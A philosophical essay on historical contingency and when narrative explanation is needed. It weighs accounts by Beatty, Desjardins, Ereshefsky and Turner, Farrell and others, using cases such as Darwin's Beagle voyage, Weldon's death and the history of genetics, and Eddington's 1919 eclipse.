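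*Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, a post on a blog about the philosophy of palaeontology, extends the rule to palaeontologists and evolutionary biologists. Its example is Robert Richards's criticism of *Darwin Deleted* (2013), in which the historian Peter Bowler imagines that Darwin fell overboard from the *Beagle* and describes how biology would have developed without him. Richards remarked that "real history with real evidence is hard enough", and objected that the narrative ignored too much. The accident at sea is a very small change, but the rule by itself does not justify the century of biology that Bowler describes afterwards, which has to rest on the other criteria.

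Niall Ferguson proposed a stricter rule in *Virtual History* (1997). Historians should treat an alternative as plausible only if surviving evidence from the time shows that people actually considered it. He used the example of Britain's entry into the war in August 1914. Many cabinet members favoured staying out until almost the last moment, and two resigned over the decision, so British neutrality counts as plausible. The rule protects against hindsight, and historians can apply it by reading documents. But people sometimes consider things that were never possible, as Walter Raleigh did when he sailed up the Orinoco in 1595 looking for the golden city of El Dorado. They also overlook things that were possible. Presumably nobody in August 1831 considered that Wedgwood might be in bed with a fever when his nephew came for advice, but he easily could have been. The rule also can't be applied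 to natural history, where nobody is considering alternatives.

Political scientists have concentrated on the periods when choices matter most. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, in *Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define a critical juncture as a period in which the usual constraints on political action are much looser, so that there is a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period is short relative to its effects, which may last for generations. Scholars often identify such periods by the large changes that followed, which is a form of backshadowing. Capoccia's *Critical Junctures* (2016) also includes "near-missed" institutional change, where a reform almost went through but did not.

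Scholars disagree about how much contingency a critical juncture needs, as the political scientist Thad Dunning has discussed. Some accounts combine contingency with determinism. In the sociologist James Mahoney's version, for example, the choice at the juncture is contingent, and what follows is close to determined.

These rules give different answers about the same event. Wedgwood's hypothetical fever requires only a tiny change to history and would probably have kept Darwin at home. It fails Ferguson's rule, and it does not fit Capoccia and Kelemen's definition because a fever is not a choice and no institutional constraints had loosened. El Dorado passes Ferguson's rule but fails any test that depends on what actually existed. The documents Ferguson wants are often the best evidence that a branch existed, but a historian who requires them will miss accidents, which are among the clearest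 cases of contingency.

### Could genetics have followed Weldon?

In *Disputed Inheritance* (2023), the historian of science Gregory Radick argued in detail that the study of heredity could have developed differently. In 1866 the friar Gregor Mendel reported that crossing yellow-seeded peas with green-seeded peas produced only yellow seeds. In the next generation, about one seed in four was green. Botanists drew attention to his paper in 1900, and the Cambridge biologist William Bateson made Mendel's scheme the basis of a new science, which he named genetics.

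The Oxford zoologist W. F. R. Weldon disagreed with him. In 1902 he published pictures of peas from commercial varieties whose colours ran gradually from green to yellow. He came to think that the effect of an inherited factor depends on the rest of the organism's inheritance and on its surroundings, and that Mendel's neat categories were a special case. Weldon was working on a book about inheritance when he died of pneumonia in April 1906, aged 46. Radick argues that genetics took the form it did, and so quickly, because of how this debate turned out. With a different outcome, biologists might have put interaction at the centre of the subject and treated Mendel's peas as an exception.

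Weldon's survival is an easy alternative to accept. It requires only that a man in his forties recover from an illness, so it satisfies the minimal rewrite rule, and it branches off from actual events in the spring of 1906. The debate also passes Ferguson's rule. *Narratives of contingency as historical evidence for philosophical arguments of contingency*, by Wessel de Cock, notes that Radick set out to "take seriously what those involved took seriously", and that both men in the debate believed the future of biology was at stake. Their belief is good evidence that they did not think the matter settled, though people in the middle of a quarrel tend to overrate its importance.

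The case fits the definition of a critical juncture less neatly. In the early 1900s there were hardly any posts or textbooks in the study of heredity, so a few people's choices could plausibly have shaped it. But if the decisive event was Weldon's death, it wasn't a choice. Loose constraints in Britain may also not have been enough to change the whole discipline, because biologists and plant breeders in the United States were taking up Mendel's scheme too. De Cock credits Radick with being explicit about how the local British debate connects with the development of the whole discipline, and this connection is the part of the argument most open to challenge.

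It is harder to judge what would have happened if Weldon had recovered. According to Radick, Mendelism spread so well after 1906 largely because it offered a "combination of teachable principles, tractable problems, and technological promise". Lecturers could have students count peas, and breeders could hope to fix a useful trait. Mendelism would have had these advantages even if Weldon had lived. Someone applying Weber's procedure would have to judge whether a finished book and twenty more years of argument could have outweighed them. General experience of how scientists choose their problems suggests that this would have been difficult.

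Swaim's ecological approach leads to a similar doubt. If the central subject is the science of heredity, its environment included universities, breeders and donors, and Mendelism suited all of them. Still, Britain had room for more than one approach. Weldon's ally, the statistician Karl Pearson, kept a rival school of heredity going in London for decades, and after 1911 he held a chair endowed by the estate of Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin. Radick and Annie Jamieson have since taught an experimental course that put interaction first, as Weldon might have, and reported that their students came away less inclined to see genes as destiny. This suggests that such a course can be taught now, by teachers who know how the subject turned out, but it is weaker evidence about what was possible in 1906.

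Some philosophers would demand more of Radick. Ian Hacking held that an alternative science has to be about as successful as the one we have, and summed up the challenge to his opponents as "Put Up or Shut Up". De Cock reports the philosopher Léna Soler's complaint that defenders of inevitability can always ask for more proof of success. He also cites Jeroen Bouterse, who would define a genuine alternative by its "branching off" from the same earlier state, which is close to Beatty's condition. Bouterse admits that the demand for success seems justified at first sight, because counting less successful alternatives makes it trivially true that science could have gone differently.

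Whether Radick needs to meet Hacking's standard depends on which outcome he is explaining. Biologists would probably have found genes on chromosomes by many routes, with or without Weldon. The order in which textbooks introduce genetics and what generations of students concluded about the power of genes could more easily have been different. Both seem more likely to have changed if Weldon had recovered in April 1906.

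## How an alternative that never happened can explain one that did

Weldon's recovery never happened, so it cannot have caused anything. Yet if Radick is right, we have to mention it to explain why generations of students learned about heredity from Mendel's peas. Beatty's "Narrative Possibility and Narrative Explanation" argues that a narrative explains an outcome by citing the branch that events took at a juncture and showing that another open branch would have led to a different outcome. Weldon's death is the event that had effects, and we compare it with his recovery to find out whether it made any difference to the outcome.

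### Desjardins's three conditions

In 2011 Desjardins listed three conditions for a process in which history matters, which Ereshefsky and Turner quote. Paraphrased, they are:

1. There are several possible past states.
2. There are several possible outcomes.
3. The outcome depends causally on the past, so that its probability changes with the historical conditions that came about.

The tree with two forks meets the first condition because either B1 or B2 could follow A, and the second because the outcome could be C1 or C2. If we write P(C1 | B1) for the probability of C1 once B1 has happened, the third condition requires that

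P(C1 | B1) ≠ P(C1 | B2).

The gap between these two numbers measures how much the first juncture mattered to C1. The probability of C1 for someone standing at A combines both routes:

P(C1) = P(B1) × P(C1 | B1) + P(B2) × P(C1 | B2).

In Ereshefsky and Turner's example, C1 cannot follow B2, so P(C1) is P(B1) multiplied by the probability of C1 after B1, which is 0.5. If P(B1) drops from 0.5 to 0.2, P(C1) falls from 0.25 to 0.1. The juncture is just as important as before, because C1 still has a probability of 0.5 after B1 and zero after B2.

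Now suppose that C1 can also follow B2, again with a probability of 0.5. Then P(C1) is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 whatever the probability of B1. B1 was still contingent per se, since B2 might have happened instead, but it explains nothing about C1, so even an accurate history of the first fork would not help readers understand the outcome.

The table sets these cases side by side and adds one in which B1 was nearly certain.

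| P(B1) | P(C1) after B1 | P(C1) after B2 | P(C1) at A | Rise in P(C1) when B1 happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column equals P(B2) multiplied by the gap between the two middle columns. This product combines Beatty's two requirements for an event worth narrating, that the audience could not have derived it and that it was consequential. The first factor is zero if B2 had no chance of happening, and the second is zero if C1 was equally likely on both branches. The third row comes close to the line of dominoes, where each fall matters to the last one but the audience learns almost nothing new from it.

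Desjardins had approached the idea differently in his doctoral thesis, *Historicity in biology* (2009), where he argued that historical processes are above all processes that can preserve traces of what came before. His third condition fits this view well. If C1 can only follow B1, anyone who sees C1 knows that B1 happened. If C1 is equally likely after B1 or its alternative, seeing C1 doesn't help you tell which of them happened, just as you can't tell where the marble at rest in the bowl started.

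The conditions are easy to meet, though. A juncture that raises the probability of an outcome from 0.50 to 0.51 satisfies the third, but few historians would think it worth discussing. Ereshefsky and Turner object, more seriously, that the conditions also cover Hempel's kind of explanation. Someone puts a piece of copper into sulphuric acid and it dissolves. The person might not have done so, and then the copper would have stayed whole. The outcome depends on which of two possible pasts occurred, but a chemical law explains it without any narrative. Desjardins does distinguish this dependence on a starting point from path dependence, in which the route matters as well. Ereshefsky and Turner think that historians are interested in path dependence, and that Beatty and Desjardins blur the distinction by counting both as historical.

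### Farrell's account of when a story is needed

Comparing probabilities can also pick out events that accompany an outcome without explaining it. A storm is more likely when a barometer has fallen than when it has not, but the reading doesn't explain the storm, because both result from a drop in air pressure. Similarly, if Wedgwood had supported his nephew Darwin only because he had heard that Darwin's father was about to give way, his support would have accompanied the voyage without causing it.

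The philosopher James Woodward dealt with such cases in his interventionist theory of causation (2003). An intervention, in his sense, changes one factor and affects the outcome only through that factor. If we push the barometer's needle down with a finger, no storm follows. One factor causes another if, in at least some background circumstances, an intervention on the first would change the second or its probability. Woodward calls the relationship unstable when it holds in very few circumstances.

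Farrell uses this idea to argue that a causal explanation takes the form of a narrative when we want to explain a particular event that has an unstable relationship with its "first relevant cause", the starting point determined by our question and background theory. Her account correctly implies that the copper example needs no narrative, because putting copper in the acid leads to the same result in most circumstances.

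Her own example is a hypothesis from the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy's book *Mothers and Others* about why humans, unlike other apes, developed language, exceptional cooperation and a complex grasp of what others are thinking. The story begins with the last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos. The ancestor's mental abilities clearly influenced ours, but the relationship is very unstable, since the same starting point also led to chimpanzees and bonobos. Hrdy connects that ancestor to us through a series of events. Some change in the environment favoured cooperative breeding, in which adults other than the mother help to raise the young. Children could then spend longer growing up, which allowed for larger brains, and natural selection could work on those brains to produce the abilities we have.

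Farrell redraws this story as a causal graph, with a variable for each stage and arrows between them. If *b* stands for the ancestor's abilities and *e* for ours, P(*e* | *b*) is hardly different from P(*e*). Each event that Hrdy adds should raise the probability of *e* given everything in the story so far. This gives Farrell three ways to evaluate a narrative explanation:

1. how much the proposed events raise the probability of the outcome;
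2. how well the evidence supports the claim that these events occurred;
3. how well the evidence supports the causal links between them.

A story can have good evidence for a causal link but little evidence that the cause occurred. Hrdy's evidence that cooperative breeding makes animals more tolerant of sharing food comes from living species of monkey. It supports the link but can't show that our ancestors bred cooperatively. Farrell thinks this is why philosophers sometimes treat such narratives as accounts of how something could have happened. In her view, they are hypotheses about what did happen, and they are only partly supported so far.

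These criteria allow an easily followed story to fail, which Gallie's account of following a story does not. Other philosophers have given weight to a narrative's coherence, or to the difficulty of producing a consistent one about complicated events. Farrell replies that consistency is only a minimum requirement for considering a hypothesis.

Farrell also has an explanation for why detail helps, a question that Ereshefsky and Turner leave open. They borrow Gallie's terms "thicken", for filling a narrative's gaps, and "tighten", for showing how its outcome depended on earlier stages. Their example is that insects have two pairs of wings, while birds have one. According to the biologist Sean Carroll, insect wings descend from the gills of ancient aquatic crustaceans, which had appendages on many segments of the body. This ancestry explains how two pairs were possible, but not why there are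 two instead of five. Carroll adds a sequence of changes in regulatory genes that removed appendages first from the tail end and then from the abdomen, and finally left wings only on the thorax. Ereshefsky and Turner say that such additions bring the path "into sharper focus". Farrell objects that this is only a metaphor for more detail. She argues that the detail helps because each step makes the actual outcome more probable than it was without that step.

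She allows that added events do not always raise the probability, and the voyage of the *Beagle* suggests that the exceptions are important. Darwin's refusal on 30 August made it less likely that he would sail, but a story that left it out would give Wedgwood's letter nothing to overturn. Keeping only the events that favoured the voyage would move back toward the version in which Darwin's beetles and his tour of Wales lead smoothly to the ship. Setbacks belong in the story because they show where the outcome was in doubt, and on this point Beatty's account is better than a rule that every event should make the outcome more likely.

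Farrell's criterion also depends on where the story begins. Because of the condition Darwin's father had set, Wedgwood's support led quite reliably to his father's consent. An explanation that starts with Wedgwood's support therefore takes one sentence, while one that starts with Henslow's letter has to cover the whole week. Farrell accepts that our aims determine where the story begins, so whether an event needs a narrative depends on the question someone asks about it.

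### Must the alternative have been open?

Farrell's account doesn't require an alternative to have been historically possible, because an intervention is a change that we suppose. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, also starts from Woodward's work and draws this conclusion explicitly. He thinks philosophers have worried too much about which alternatives are plausible and too little about how to work out what would have followed from them.

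For Virmajoki, an explanation answers a question of the form "Why X rather than Y?" It names a factor Z and an alternative W such that, if W had been the case instead of Z, Y would have happened instead of X. A list of the events that led up to X doesn't explain X in this sense, even if it is complete and in the right order, because it doesn't show what depended on what.

His main example is the astronomer Arthur Eddington's observation of the 1919 solar eclipse, which needs different explanations depending on the alternative we contrast it with. Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that the sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 1.74 seconds of arc, twice the figure from a Newtonian calculation, and Eddington announced a result that agreed with Einstein. One question is why someone made this observation in 1919 rather than years later. Eddington was a Quaker and a pacifist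 who hoped to bring British and German scientists back together after the war, and Virmajoki thinks that without this motive the observation would probably have had to wait. Another question is why Eddington reported Einstein's figure rather than the Newtonian one. If he read his photographs soundly, the explanation is that gravity bends light by that amount, and his religion is irrelevant. But some historians have suspected him of choosing the photographs that suited Einstein, and if they are right, his sympathies are part of this explanation too.

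The contrast also helps exclude some irrelevant alternatives, as Beatty's open branches do. The blog post *Narratives and Causal Explanation*, which uses the same case, points out that nobody would have observed anything if the Earth had exploded. But an explosion would have ruled out both figures, so the Earth's survival doesn't explain why Eddington reported one rather than the other. The meteorite that never hit Shrewsbury is harder to exclude with a contrast, since it would have kept Darwin from sailing. In that case, it still helps to be able to say that no meteorite was on its way.

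Virmajoki has a good argument against requiring alternatives to be plausible. Suppose we want to know what depended on some event C, but we ask instead about D, the most plausible circumstances in which C would not have happened. D may have effects of its own, so we would learn what depended on D. If we want to know what followed from Eddington's success, it is better to suppose that clouds covered the sun and everything else stayed the same than to invent an Eddington who had lost interest in the project. The historian Richard Evans defended Fogel's study of the American economy on the grounds that Fogel was measuring what the railways contributed, and never claimed that the country might not have built them. Evans concluded that Fogel was not really writing counterfactual history. Virmajoki considers the study a good example of a counterfactual, and I see no reason to disagree.

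*Narratives and Causal Explanation* separates the two questions with a pair of everyday examples. The author is not a famous footballer because his genes made him slow, and he is sitting on a chair instead of a couch because he decided to. Each explanation names something that, had it been different, would have changed the outcome. But only the second outcome was contingent, because he could easily have chosen the couch, whereas his having different genes is far-fetched.

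An alternative can explain an outcome even if it was never open, as Fogel's America without railways does. Beatty's condition seems to matter because he wants to explain outcomes *as* contingent, which takes more than showing what they depended on. Wedgwood's advice explains the voyage because the voyage depended on it. The voyage was contingent because it depended on his advice and he could easily have advised against it.

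Virmajoki's form of question also shows a limit on how fully a contingent outcome can be explained. Suppose that in the tree B1 has happened and C1 then follows, although C2 could have followed from exactly the same past. C1 happened rather than whatever would have come after B2 because B1 happened. But nothing earlier in the tree explains why C1 happened rather than C2, since everything earlier was compatible with both. If C1 was contingent per se in Beatty's strict sense, no such explanation exists. Hempel would have counted this as a failure to explain C1. Beatty can reply that the narrator has reported how things stood, and that an account in which C1 had to follow would be false. I think both are right, but about different questions. The story explains how C1 became possible and how the outcomes after B2 were ruled out, but it can only report that C1 then happened rather than C2.

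### Finding out where the other branch led

The least well-supported probability in Desjardins's comparison is P(C1 | B2), because it concerns a branch that never happened. Historians have letters and photographs from the branch that did happen, but for the other they have to rely on generalisations about how such situations develop. Virmajoki regards this as the hard part of counterfactual reasoning.

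Some claims about what would have happened are easy to assess. Tetlock and Belkin reject the claim that the United States would have invaded Cuba in 1962 if the Soviet Union had not put missiles there, since American leaders had considered an invasion and decided it was not worth it. The only generalisation needed is that leaders tend to act consistently. Showing that a community accepted a new theory because of its members' ages is harder. The physicist Max Planck said that new scientific truths win when their opponents die, and a historian would have to judge whether that is generally true and then study the community's membership and debates. To say how physics would have developed without Einstein and Eddington, a historian would also need a view about the role of observation in persuading scientists.

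It is harder to say what would have happened the further we get from the original change, because each change has several effects, those effects have effects of their own, and outside accidents can interrupt any of them. Virmajoki cites the philosopher Helen Zhao, who argues that historians can follow single statements about what would have happened but that whole narratives are harder to follow. So a narrator can often say with some confidence that events would have left their actual path at a juncture, but with much less confidence where they would have ended up. The first claim is often enough. To show that Wedgwood made a difference, we need to know that Darwin would otherwise have stayed at home in 1831, but not what he would have done there.

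In relying on generalisations, the difference-making accounts agree with Hempel that one event's coming before another is not enough to connect them. They disagree with him about what the connection requires. On their view, a rule that holds for one kind of institution in one period can support a claim about what would have happened there, even if it has exceptions and nobody could deduce the outcome from it. Virmajoki (2020), in *What Should We Require from an Account of Explanation in Historiography?*, concludes that explanations in history do not differ fundamentally from those in many other fields, which, if true, makes it less clear why history should need stories.

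### What the story adds to the diagram

An explanation is not essentially narrative if we could give it just as well in another form. Roth proposed this test, and Farrell adopts it. We can tell the story of petrol flowing through an engine and moving a car, but we could explain the car's motion just as well by describing the mechanism. Roth also thinks that what a history explains cannot be detached from its narrative, so many histories would count as essentially narrative. We can use the same test to ask whether a tree with probabilities on its branches leaves out anything that a narrative of the same events contains.

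There is a strong case that the tree leaves out nothing important. The pattern of dependence provides the explanation, and a diagram shows that pattern more clearly than prose. Anyone who fills in the tree has to enter a figure for C1 after B2, whereas a narrator can omit it and leave readers to assume that the first fork was decisive because it was exciting. A story based on the last row of the table would be just as dramatic as one based on the first. The Berlin shots would also make a good scene, though Weber suggested that they explain little.

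Stories also have trouble with causes that are not events. *Narratives and Causal Explanation* gives the example of the First World War, which cut British scientists off from German ones. A story can describe particular letters that failed to arrive, but other attempts to communicate would have failed too, so the individual failures hardly matter. The war mattered as a condition that lasted for years and affected every path events could have taken. In a model, it would lower the probability of contact on every branch. Fogel's statistical model of the economy explained what railways contributed without telling a story.

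The first argument for narrative is that it takes a historian who knows the story to draw a tree of possible outcomes, deciding that there was a fork on 31 August 1831, what the options were, and which other forks to leave out. Most of the branches also have no known probabilities. We have good reasons to think Wedgwood might have sided with Darwin's father, but no set of similar cases from which to calculate how often that would happen. A narrative can give those reasons without a number, while the tree needs one that would look more exact than anything we know.

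A diagram with an arrow from "Wedgwood writes a letter" to "Darwin's father consents" also leaves out why the letter worked. Darwin's father had said what would change his mind, and he thought well of Wedgwood's judgement. These reasons could be added to the diagram, but with enough additions the labels become sentences that the reader has to follow in order, and the diagram becomes a story. A diagram of the Eddington case would have to include a four-year war, an eclipse that lasted minutes, a theory that Einstein had to correct in 1915 and a letter about it that reached Eddington from Leiden in 1916. Adrian Currie calls narratives like this complex, meaning that they draw on many specific factors at different scales and no general model covers them.

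Farrell's position softens the dispute somewhat. She thinks that when the relationship between beginning and end is unstable, a causal explanation has to go through a particular sequence of events, so narrative explanation is not a strategy we choose from among several. That sequence has a narrative's features whether someone writes it as prose or draws it. Hrdy's chapters and Farrell's graph then give the same explanation, which requires the order of the events and their dependence on one another but not the sentences. If she is right, narrative in the literary sense is one of several suitable forms, and Beatty's phrase "especially good" commits him to no more than that. It has an advantage in cases with many junctures of different kinds and hardly any numbers, as in much of history.

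A tree diagram can also test a story that someone has already told. In Radick's history of genetics, the first fork is whether Weldon recovered from his illness in 1906, and nearly everyone would agree that he might have. The dispute is over the probability that Mendel's scheme would have dominated the textbooks even if Weldon had lived to oppose it. The closer that is to its probability given his death, the less his death explains about the textbooks. Radick gives reasons for thinking that the two probabilities are far apart, and the tree shows a reader who wants to challenge him which reasons to examine.

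## Whether historical narrative needs contingency

Suppose Radick's critics are right, and Mendel's scheme would have filled the textbooks even if Weldon had recovered from pneumonia. On Beatty's account, a historian then has much less reason to tell the story, because narratives are valuable for marking the points where an outcome was still in doubt. Yet historians write long books about outcomes they believe were inevitable, and readers seem to learn from them.

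Ereshefsky and Turner raise this difficulty and three others. They reduce the views of Beatty and Desjardins to two claims. The first is that historicity, the quality that makes history matter to an outcome, involves both contingency per se and causal dependence. The second is that historicity makes a narrative explanation appropriate.

"Appropriate" could mean that only outcomes contingent in both senses need a narrative, or that a narrative will explain any such outcome well. A critic can challenge the first reading with an outcome that was not contingent but still needs a narrative, and the second with a contingent outcome that doesn't need one. Ereshefsky and Turner try both objections. Beatty's phrase in *What are narratives good for?*, "especially good", is weaker than either reading.

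### Stories in a world without chance

In their joint manuscript, Beatty, Desjardins and a third author wrote that "history only really matters in an indeterministic world". Ereshefsky and Turner reply that people with limited knowledge would want stories in a deterministic world too. The voyage of the *Beagle* illustrates their point. Even if the state of the universe in 1830 had already fixed that Wedgwood would support his nephew Darwin's wish to join the voyage, nobody alive could have worked that out, and Darwin's biographers would still have just as much to tell.

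Gould did not tie contingency to indeterminism either. He wrote that it is not "the titration of determinism by randomness", that is, not a lawful process with some chance added. He did compare survival in the Cambrian to a lottery, but Turner takes this to mean only that the draw favoured no particular kind of animal. Causes can still determine which tickets win a fair lottery. We also can't tell from the word "contingency" alone whether indeterminism is meant. Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, found eight distinct uses of the word and made "deterministic contingency" one of the three classes in his own scheme.

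Beatty's best reply is that no actual reader knows the laws and all the relevant initial conditions, as the reader in his thought experiment does. He could therefore drop indeterminism and draw his tree at the level of description that historians use, as with the fair coin. In 1906 a doctor could have said that a man of 46 with pneumonia might live or die. That would have been true of such patients in general, even if the state of Weldon's lungs had already determined whether he would die.

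Farrell thinks that this retreat weakens Beatty's account too much. Without indeterminacy, she argues, the account has only causal dependence, which isn't enough to determine which causal sequences call for a narrative. But Beatty can still appeal to probability. In the branching tree, the importance of B1 depended partly on how likely B2 had been, and the doctor's kind of chance can supply that probability as well as irreducible chance can. The objection defeats the tie between stories and an indeterministic world, but Beatty can still connect stories to uncertainty.

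### Outcomes that were coming anyway

Historical narrative may not require even uncertainty. In *Contingency and History*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny (2016), who later wrote the defence of story-telling with Adrian Currie, asked why some courses of human history are robust and others fragile. If an admiral has a stroke at the crucial moment and his fleet loses the battle, the military factors beforehand would probably not explain the defeat. The historian needs an actual-sequence explanation, which relates the particular events that led to the outcome. For other outcomes, Sterelny offers a robust process explanation, which shows that the outcome would have come about by many different routes. He developed the distinction from work by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit.

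Sterelny's most familiar robust case is the First World War. He argues that so many conditions for a war were in place by 1914 that the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand made little difference, because some other incident would have started one. He also counts Europe's shift to smaller families and the retreat of bubonic plague from the west and centre of the continent as robust. He traces much of the fragility in human history to chains of command, which let one person's decisions or health affect everyone else. He finds robustness where many people act within fairly stable institutions.

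Another of his examples is the "secular cycle" of Peter Turchin, who looks for general patterns in the rise and fall of empires. Collins summarizes it in *Cliodynamics and complexity*. As a population grows, workers outnumber jobs, the poorest become poorer, and an elite forms. Eventually the elite has too many members, who fight each other for power until the society collapses and the cycle starts again. A shorter cycle of about fifty years runs on top of this one. One generation responds violently to injustice, its sons live with the results and avoid conflict, and their children turn to violence again. Collins finds such cycles hard to reconcile with the view that history is the outcome of a complex system, so Turchin's pattern may be less regular than the example requires.

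Ereshefsky and Turner conclude that historical narratives can explain highly probable outcomes, and that some of them "do not even describe contingent series of events". Desjardins could accept the point about probability, because his conditions set no upper limit on how likely an outcome may be. In the tree with two forks, suppose B1 has a probability of 0.9, and C1 has a probability of 0.95 after B1 and 0.1 after B2. The probability of C1 at the start is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.865. Someone at A could predict C1 with some confidence, even though C1 depends heavily on the first fork.

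Beatty could also deny that robust process explanations are narratives. A theory about what happens to all empires could be stated as a few relationships between population, wages and the size of the elite, and would explain just as much. By Roth's test, it is no more essentially narrative than the story of petrol flowing through an engine. Farrell likewise matches narrative with Sterelny's actual-sequence explanations. Even Currie and Sterelny recall in a footnote that Sterelny had identified narrative with explanations with "particular modal properties", meaning particular implications about what could have happened.

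This reply works for Turchin's cycle, but not for every outcome that would have happened anyway. Farrell imagines that her cat begins to push a glass vase off the kitchen table just as her partner bumps into the table and an earthquake shakes it. The vase would have fallen even if one of these had not happened, so its fall was robust. But no single robust process explains why it fell, so an explanation has to include the cat, the partner and the earthquake. Robustness therefore doesn't guarantee that a general model can replace the story.

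Beatty could answer that the fall was contingent upon the three events together, and that nobody could have predicted at breakfast that they would coincide. He could treat the First World War similarly, since an outcome that looks certain from one starting point can look very uncertain from an earlier one. The war may have been close to inevitable by 1914, but the alliances and rivalries that made it so might not have developed.

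But if Beatty can always move the start of the story further back, almost any outcome becomes contingent, because the conditions that made it inevitable might never have arisen. The marble at the bottom of the bowl is contingent too if we go back to the potter, who could have made a plate. The claim that only contingent outcomes need narratives would then exclude almost nothing. If the historian's question fixes the starting point instead, the claim is false. A historian who agrees with Sterelny and starts in 1912 can still explain how the war came about by showing how the ways of avoiding it closed one after another. A law could not give readers this explanation, even though changing any single event in the story would not have prevented the war.

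To show that the war did not depend on the assassination, such a historian still has to consider a summer in which the archduke survives and argue that war follows anyway. Similarly, several of Dostoevsky's sideshadows end in the father's death. So an account of an outcome that was *not* contingent on a particular event may depend on unrealised alternatives as much as the story of Darwin's voyage does. Beatty is right that these alternatives are important in narratives, but they can show either that an outcome was fragile or that it was robust.

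### Copper in acid

Ereshefsky and Turner's copper example is also harder for Beatty to answer if the story can start at any earlier time. The outcome is contingent in both senses, because it depended on a chemist who might not have put the copper in. Yet a chemical law explains it without a story.

The definition of historical contingency in Beatty's article *Replaying Life's Tape* helps answer this. In the combined sense, a sequence is historically contingent when the earlier states are necessary or strongly necessary for the outcome but not sufficient for it. Once the copper is in the acid, the conditions are sufficient for the reaction. The only juncture came earlier, when the chemist was deciding what to do. A narrative may explain why she put the copper in, perhaps because a student had asked for a demonstration, and the law explains the rest. The account seems to treat a chemical explanation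 as a narrative only if we confuse the question of why she put the copper in with the question of why it then reacted.

Still, this answer gives the chemist's decision the same standing as Darwin's father's change of mind, though only one seems to belong to history. Ereshefsky and Turner explain the difference by path dependence, which requires an outcome to be sensitive to changes in at least two of the events leading to it. One of these may be the initial condition, but that is not enough by itself. They cite the historian of science Alistair Crombie, who described a style of reasoning in which people trace common features to a common source and then look for the causes that made its descendants different.

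Beatty could require at least one juncture between the beginning and the outcome, as in the flatfish example. That would exclude the simple version of the copper case, but not a slightly longer one. If the chemist puts the copper in, considers taking it out with tongs, and then decides to leave it, the story has two junctures but is no better. The acid still dissolves copper so regularly that it makes no difference how the copper got there, or whether it came from an old coin or a new pipe.

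In *Scientific Knowledge & the Deep Past*, Currie reserves "history" for things whose distinctive historical features affect what we can know about them. The copper has a past, but we don't need to know it to understand why the metal dissolved. It resembles the marble, whose final position doesn't show where it started. Many historical events instead result from what Glennan, in *Ephemeral mechanisms and historical explanation*, calls ephemeral and capricious processes, and the details of how those events came about matter more.

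So the copper example gives Beatty no reason to doubt that only contingent outcomes need narratives. It shows that an outcome can be contingent in both senses and still not need a narrative, because a law covers everything after the first step.

### Why Cecilia bought apples

Ereshefsky and Turner also tell a story that no law covers. Ada runs for a train and catches it. She happens to stand next to a stranger called Benson, and her shopping bag reminds him that he needs groceries, so he gets off at the next stop. In the shop, Cecilia, who is looking for fruit, sees him put some apples in his basket and decides to buy some too.

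Every step in the story could easily have gone another way, and each led to the next. Ereshefsky and Turner still find it "not sufficiently explanatory" as an answer to why Cecilia bought apples, though they allow that it could answer the question in some contexts. They think it lacks what Gallie called "continuity in direction of development". The story passes from Ada to Benson to Cecilia without following any of them, reporting one thing after another.

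Beatty has an answer that doesn't need the notion of direction. Cecilia was already shopping for fruit, so she might well have bought apples anyway. Suppose she buys them on 40 per cent of such visits, and on 60 per cent when she has just seen somebody else take some. Suppose also that if Ada catches the train, there is a one in a hundred chance that Benson ends up choosing apples in front of Cecilia. Ada's run then raises the probability of the purchase from 40 to 40.2 per cent. On these figures the first half of the story contributes almost nothing, and a historian using Desjardins's comparison of probabilities would leave it out. Seeing Benson take apples raises the probability from 40 to 60 per cent, so "she saw someone else taking some" is quite a good explanation.

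If we accept this answer, an early event that barely changes the probability of a distant outcome can still matter if the outcome couldn't have happened without it. If *Pikaia* was an ancestor of ours, its survival in the Cambrian may have raised the probability of human beings only very slightly, but without it that probability would have been zero. Cecilia, by contrast, could have bought apples without Ada.

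Ereshefsky and Turner could meet the objection by changing their example. Cecilia could be someone who never thinks of buying fruit unless she sees another customer do it, and who shops at a place where nobody but Benson ever buys apples. The story would still move from one person to the next, but an old proverb changes subject in the same way: for want of a nail the shoe was lost, for want of a shoe the horse was lost, and so on through the rider and the battle to the loss of the kingdom. No one thing persists through the whole sequence, yet people have long accepted it as an explanation of how a kingdom can fall. We also care more about kingdoms than about apples, so some of what seems to be missing from Cecilia's story may be a reason to be interested, which is the complaint behind Labov's "So what?".

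The apple example therefore shows that contingency at every step is not enough to make a good historical explanation. It is weaker evidence that the explanation also needs a direction of development. The apple explanation fails partly because it includes steps that make hardly any difference, and Beatty already has a reason to leave those out.

### Following one thing through its changes

Ereshefsky and Turner's own account starts from the idea of a central subject. The philosopher David Hull, who credited the idea to Morton White, described it in 1975 as "the main strand around which the historical narrative is woven". A central subject has to exist at particular places and times. Copper in general can't be one, but the copper dome of a particular church could be, and so could a line of descent connecting ancestors' traits with those of their descendants.

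The account also requires a direction. The narrator arranges events in the order in which they affected the subject, so that listeners sense the story approaching the outcome, though people usually recognise the direction only afterwards. The subject need not change much. Swallows have continued to build nests in much the same ways, and a biologist can explain this by tracing the forces that kept the behaviour stable.

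Suppose instead that Ada gives Benson a cold on the train and he passes it on to Cecilia beside the apples. The meetings are the same as before, and just as accidental, but a doctor would now accept the story as an explanation of why Cecilia is ill. The virus's line of descent runs through all three people, which gives the story a persisting central subject, and we can use it to decide which parts of their day belong in the story. But Cecilia's illness also depends on Ada much more than Cecilia's purchase did, so the example doesn't show that a central subject matters independently of causal dependence.

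The Hawaiian Islands are a better test, because their history has a central subject and hardly any junctures. Ereshefsky and Turner take the subject to be the whole archipelago. By their figures, Kauai in the west formed about five million years ago, Oahu about three million years ago, and the island of Hawaii in the east, which is still growing, only about 400,000 years ago. The Pacific plate carried each island north-west, away from a roughly stationary hot spot.

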